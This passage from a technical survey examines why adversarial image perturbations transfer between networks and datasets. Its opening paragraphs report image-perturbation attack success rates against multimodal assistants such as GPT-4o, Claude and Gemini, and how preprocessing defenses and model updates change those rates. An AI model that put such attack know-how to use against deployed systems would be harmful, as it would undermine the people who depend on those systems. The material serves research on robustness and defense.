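Zhao and colleagues also tested processing that a service might apply to a picture before its model receives it. JPEG compression at quality 75 made little difference, leaving attack success rates of 97% on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude 3.7 and 82% on Gemini 2.5. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to the picture and uses an image generator to remove it, lowered these rates much more. A mild version reduced them to 72%, 20% and 56%, and a stronger one to 6 to 8%. The stronger version comes close to redrawing the picture, so it could also remove details that customers need.

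Attack success can rise or fall when a model is updated. Against OpenAI's models, it fell from 100% on GPT-5 to 60% on GPT-6 Astra. Against Claude, it fell from 67% on version 3.7 to 30% on version 4.0, then rose to 97% on Sonnet 5.5. GPT-4o rated the answers from the earlier models and GPT-6.1 Sol rated those from the newest, so some of these differences may come from the scoring.

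## Why do perturbations transfer across domains at all?

An attacker computes a perturbation from one network's responses. It can disturb a second network, trained on other images and labels, only if both networks respond to some of the same pixel changes. The table lists the main explanations of what the networks share, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What the networks share | What it predicts |
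|---|---|---|
| Early features | Detectors of edges, colours and other simple patterns | Attacks on early layers transfer best, whatever the target's dataset |
| Fragile features | Faint patterns in the data that go with a label | Transfer weakens as the datasets become less alike |
| Texture | Reliance on local texture | Repeated textures work, even drawn without a network |
| Frequency | Sensitivity to detail of the same fineness | Transfer is strongest between datasets with the same vulnerable frequencies |
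| Dominance | A response to the pattern that outweighs the image | The images used to make the pattern matter little |
| Shared pretraining | Starting weights learned from the same data | Networks trained separately resist each other's perturbations |

Wang and colleagues take CDA's results as proof of a "shared adversarial space". This phrase restates the finding that perturbations transfer but doesn't identify what the networks have in common.

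### Are early layers interchangeable?

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers above them on the other half. If the resulting network was as accurate as one trained only on that half, the copied layers were general. A control repeated the procedure within one half, because freezing alone can lower accuracy. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and newly trained layers can't always restore the fit.

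Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly with layer 3 and further with layers 4 to 7. By the last layer tested, accuracy had dropped by 8%, or by 25% when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones.

This shows that one network's early features are useful for another task, but not that one perturbation would disturb two separately trained networks. However, Yosinski and colleagues note that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn edge and colour detectors in their first layer, even when their tasks differ.

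On VGG-16, attacking a middle layer usually works better than attacking the earliest ones, which suggests that early features are not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as a reason for BIA to attack intermediate layers. The control partly supports them, because most of the accuracy lost in layers 3 to 5 came from the broken match between layers, so the features themselves may still have been fairly general. The SVHN result is harder to reconcile with the early-feature explanation, since BIA hardly affects a classifier of house numbers even though it surely needs edge detectors.

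The study also found that when the copied layers were fine-tuned on the second half for 450,000 steps, the networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than ones trained only on that half. Longer training didn't account for the gain. The first dataset therefore still affected the networks after retraining, and a medical network pretrained on ImageNet could likewise keep features from it.

### Predictive but fragile features

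Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn faint patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. For a classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they call any number f(x) computed from the image a feature. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

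E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose one feature averages 0.9 and a perturbation can lower it by 1.5 on every image. That feature is useful but not robust, because its average under attack is −0.6. A feature that averages 0.6 and can fall by only 0.2 is robust, though it predicts the label less well on clean images. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the network relies on both.

To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

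1. Take an image, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until a trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Save the perturbed image with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

The new network reached 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 88% on a reduced version of ImageNet. In a harder version of the experiment, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The visible content of the images then pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 44% and 64%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned class.

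This explanation also predicts which networks are easy to fool. Five architectures learned from images perturbed using a ResNet-50, and those that learned most were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often. Five is a small number, but a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, which Ilyas and colleagues discuss, supports the same conclusion. He constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and networks couldn't learn a good classifier from them.

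These features are specific to a dataset. They explain why two classifiers of the same kind of photograph share weaknesses, but a pattern that helps to recognise goldfish has no obvious use in diagnosing pneumonia. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a possible link by distinguishing fragile features that are only artefacts of a dataset from those entangled with robust features, such as a faint trace of a visible shape. Artefacts should matter only within their dataset, but entangled features could matter wherever the same shapes occur. This might also explain why adversarial training, which favours robust features, made a ResNet-50's features more useful for attacks in the NRDM study.

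The targeted attacks by Inkawhich and colleagues fit this idea. Making an image more lizard-like to the surrogate often made a target model with no lizard class classify it as a snake, so some of the class's meaning transferred between label sets. The STL-10 result fits less well, because STL-10's images come from ImageNet and its classifier should therefore share many fragile features with an ImageNet surrogate, but plain BIA lowered that classifier's accuracy by only about 8 points.

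### A few channels that respond to circles

Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed the texture hypothesis in 2019. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) summarizes it as the idea that networks can classify photographs well from local statistics related to texture, which small distortions easily disrupt. If so, a generator trained on ImageNet might succeed by covering every image with a misleading texture.

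The channel analysis in *NAT* supports this. It examines LTP, which attacks a whole VGG-16 layer at once. The attack changed one of the layer's 512 channels far more than the rest and a handful moderately, but left about 424 (83%) largely unaffected. Computer-generated images that strongly activate the eight most disturbed channels all contain circular textures. The perturbations from LTP and BIA look similar and hardly vary from one photograph to the next.

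Textures other than circles also work. Each of NAT's generators attacks one channel, and their perturbations have visibly different textures. One generator was the most effective against 23 of 41 ImageNet classifiers, and others were best against the rest. With a single attempt, NAT changed 84% of labels on convolutional networks, 54% on hybrid designs and 25% on transformers. That order would make sense if transfer depended on the local filters that convolutional networks use, but perturbations made with a convolutional surrogate may transfer better to convolutional targets for other reasons.

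The analysis covers one layer of one surrogate and doesn't show which channels failed in the targets. HIT, the no-box attack that draws concentric circles, provides better evidence that texture matters for the targets. It succeeded far less often when fine detail from photographs replaced the circles.

Experiments with X-rays provide only weak evidence against the texture explanation, and equally weak evidence that all image networks share a weakness. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* points out that X-rays have little texture, yet a generator trained on them against ChexNet still beat Gaussian noise. At a budget of 10, however, the margin was small on two of the three targets. The texture explanation also concerns what a network responds to, and a generator can add texture to an image that has none. ChexNet may also have kept texture detectors from ImageNet.

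### Testing one frequency at a time

Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and make up broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Yin and colleagues test a network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding one wave at a time:

x′ = x + r · v · U

U is a wave whose squared values add up to 1, v sets the strength of the perturbation, and r is randomly +1 or −1. A map shows the error rate for every frequency.

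This example uses a row of four pixels with the values 100, 100, 60 and 60, with v = 20 and r = +1. The last two columns show two measurements a network might rely on. The first subtracts the right half of the row from the left half, and the second adds the differences within each neighbouring pair.

| Added wave | New row | Left half minus right half | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
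| None | 100, 100, 60, 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Flat (+10, +10, +10, +10) | 110, 110, 70, 70 | 80 | 0 |
| Slow (+10, +10, −10, −10) | 110, 110, 50, 50 | 120 | 0 |
| Fast (+10, −10, +10, −10) | 110, 90, 70, 50 | 80 | 40 |

All three waves have the same strength, but the slow wave affects only the first measurement and the fast wave only the second. Two networks that rely on the same measurement will be sensitive to the same wave, even if they have different labels.

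Ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers were sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies tested. The strength used on ImageNet corresponds to a typical change of about 18 per pixel value in a 224 × 224 image. Some single waves of this strength lowered accuracy below 30%, and some about 1.5 times as strong lowered it below 10%. These results again show that a simple repeated pattern can greatly lower accuracy without a surrogate when the change is large.

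*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) argues that no one range of frequencies is vulnerable in every network. It restricts PGD to chosen frequencies by filtering the gradient at each step. The restriction is only approximate for attacks with a per-pixel budget, because taking the gradient's sign brings back some other frequencies. High frequencies did the most damage to ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, while low to middle frequencies did the most damage to ImageNet classifiers. The pattern was the same with VGG-16 in place of ResNet-18 and with shrunken ImageNet pictures, so neither architecture nor image size seems to cause it.

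In a second experiment, removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers by about 2% and that of ImageNet classifiers by about 35%. Networks trained on the two datasets thus rely on different kinds of detail. This doesn't contradict the ImageNet map by Yin and colleagues, which shows only the lower part of the spectrum.

Plain BIA, with a generator trained on ImageNet against VGG-16, lowered accuracy by 36 points on CIFAR-10 and by 40 on birds, cars and aircraft. If matching frequencies were enough to explain transfer, it should have done much worse on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets. Maiya and colleagues didn't test transfer between datasets.

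Frequency better explains results on adversarially trained networks. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) swapped frequency ranges between clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Middle and high frequencies from the perturbed images harmed ordinary networks, while low and middle ones harmed adversarially trained networks. This fits CDA's results, in which blurring helped only against adversarially trained networks. It may also explain why stopping the training of CDA's generators early helped against these networks, since the generators' patterns were smoother at first and had strong local detail later.

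It is less clear which frequencies matter for universal perturbations. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites work in which high frequencies dominate successful universal perturbations, but smooth Perlin noise also succeeds. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) notes similar contradictions among studies of other attacks, and reports that attacking low and high frequencies together can work better than attacking either alone.

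### When the pattern outweighs the image

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that the network treats a universal perturbation as the object and the photograph as background noise, the reverse of the usual view.

Their test compares the raw class scores for two inputs, a and b, with the scores for their sum, c = a + b. If L_a and L_c are the lists of scores for a and c, their correlation is

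cov(L_a, L_c) / (σ(L_a) · σ(L_c))

A value of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together across all classes, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The dominant input is the one whose scores correlate more strongly with the sum's. In one example, the team added a photograph of a rabbit to another photograph. The sum's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the rabbit's and 0.19 with the other photograph's, and the network classified the sum as "wood rabbit". Over 1,000 pairs of photographs, the sum received the same label as one of its parts in 445 cases. In 96% of these, that part was also the one with the higher correlation.

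The team then added a universal pattern designed to make VGG-19 classify images as "sea lion". The combined scores followed the pattern's scores and had close to zero correlation with the photograph's. A universal pattern without a chosen label also dominated the combined scores, but less strongly. By contrast, the scores of PGD perturbations made for one image had little correlation with the combined scores, so these perturbations seem to work only together with the image they were made for.

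Dominance may therefore explain why universal perturbations transfer, but not why every perturbation does. It could also explain transfer from generators such as LTP and BIA, because their perturbations hardly change from image to image.

The explanation predicts that the choice of photographs used to make a universal pattern matters little. As predicted, patterns made with images from COCO, VOC and Places365 worked nearly as well as patterns made with ImageNet images. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well. This may help explain why paintings and comics are good enough for training CDA's generators. However, in the medical tests by Minagi and colleagues, photographs were good substitutes for medical images mainly when the network had started from ImageNet weights.

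A pattern that dominates on one network doesn't necessarily dominate on another. The table shows how the "sea lion" patterns, made with COCO images and a budget of 10, performed on other ImageNet classifiers.

| Pattern made on | Target | Fooling rate | Answered "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 94% | 83% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83% | 14% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83% | 45% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55% | 2% |
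| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 37% | 0.01% |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 47% | 0.02% |

The pattern still causes errors when it is transferred between different families of networks, but it almost never makes the network predict the chosen class. What transfers is less specific than a "sea lion" feature, perhaps a texture or frequency that disturbs both networks in different ways. The fooling rates may also overstate the effect, because the paper describes them as the share of misclassified images, which could include images that the target network got wrong without the pattern.

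Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier given a geometric explanation. The directions that most quickly carry different images across a classifier's decision boundary are similar enough to lie in a small subspace, so one pattern in that subspace can push many images across. This explains why a few images are enough to make a universal pattern, but it would explain transfer between datasets only if their classifiers had similar subspaces.

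### Which evidence excludes shared pretraining?

Most of the strongest cross-domain results could also be explained by shared pretraining. The table shows which experiments rule out shared starting weights and what the networks still have in common.

| Evidence | Excludes shared weights? | What the networks still share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet generators fool bird, car and aircraft classifiers | No | Probably ImageNet weights |
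| Perturbations made with ChexNet fool ImageNet classifiers | No | Probably features learned from ImageNet |
| Transfer is stronger between networks with the same backbone, as Yu and colleagues found | No | Architecture, and often weights |
| Attacks transfer between networks trained from scratch on separate halves of ImageNet | Yes | The same collection of photographs |
| Attacks transfer between medical networks with random starting weights | Yes | The same medical dataset |
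| Networks that learn more from ResNet-50's perturbations are easier to fool with them | Yes, if trained independently as described | The same dataset |
| Universal patterns transfer between AlexNet, VGG and ResNet | Yes, because the architectures differ | ImageNet training images |
| Circles, procedural noise and single waves cause errors | Yes, because there is no surrogate | Mostly targets trained on ImageNet |
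| ImageNet generators fool CIFAR-10 classifiers | Probably | Photographs of everyday objects |

Shared weights therefore aren't necessary for transfer, but the experiments that exclude them mostly keep the kind of image the same. These experiments support explanations based on similar training data better than explanations based on a weakness common to all image networks. CIFAR-10 is the clearest exception. Its classifier probably started from random weights, yet BIA lowered its accuracy much further than PGD did with the same budget and surrogate. However, the two datasets still show similar objects.

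The relabelling test by Ilyas and colleagues could be extended to measure what transfers between more distant domains. An experimenter would train an X-ray classifier from random weights, perturb everyday photographs until it labelled them "pneumonia" or "normal", and give them those labels. A new network, also starting from random weights, would learn from these photographs alone and then classify real X-rays. Accuracy above chance would show that the perturbations carry features useful for X-rays. Repeating the test with ImageNet starting weights would show how much pretraining adds.
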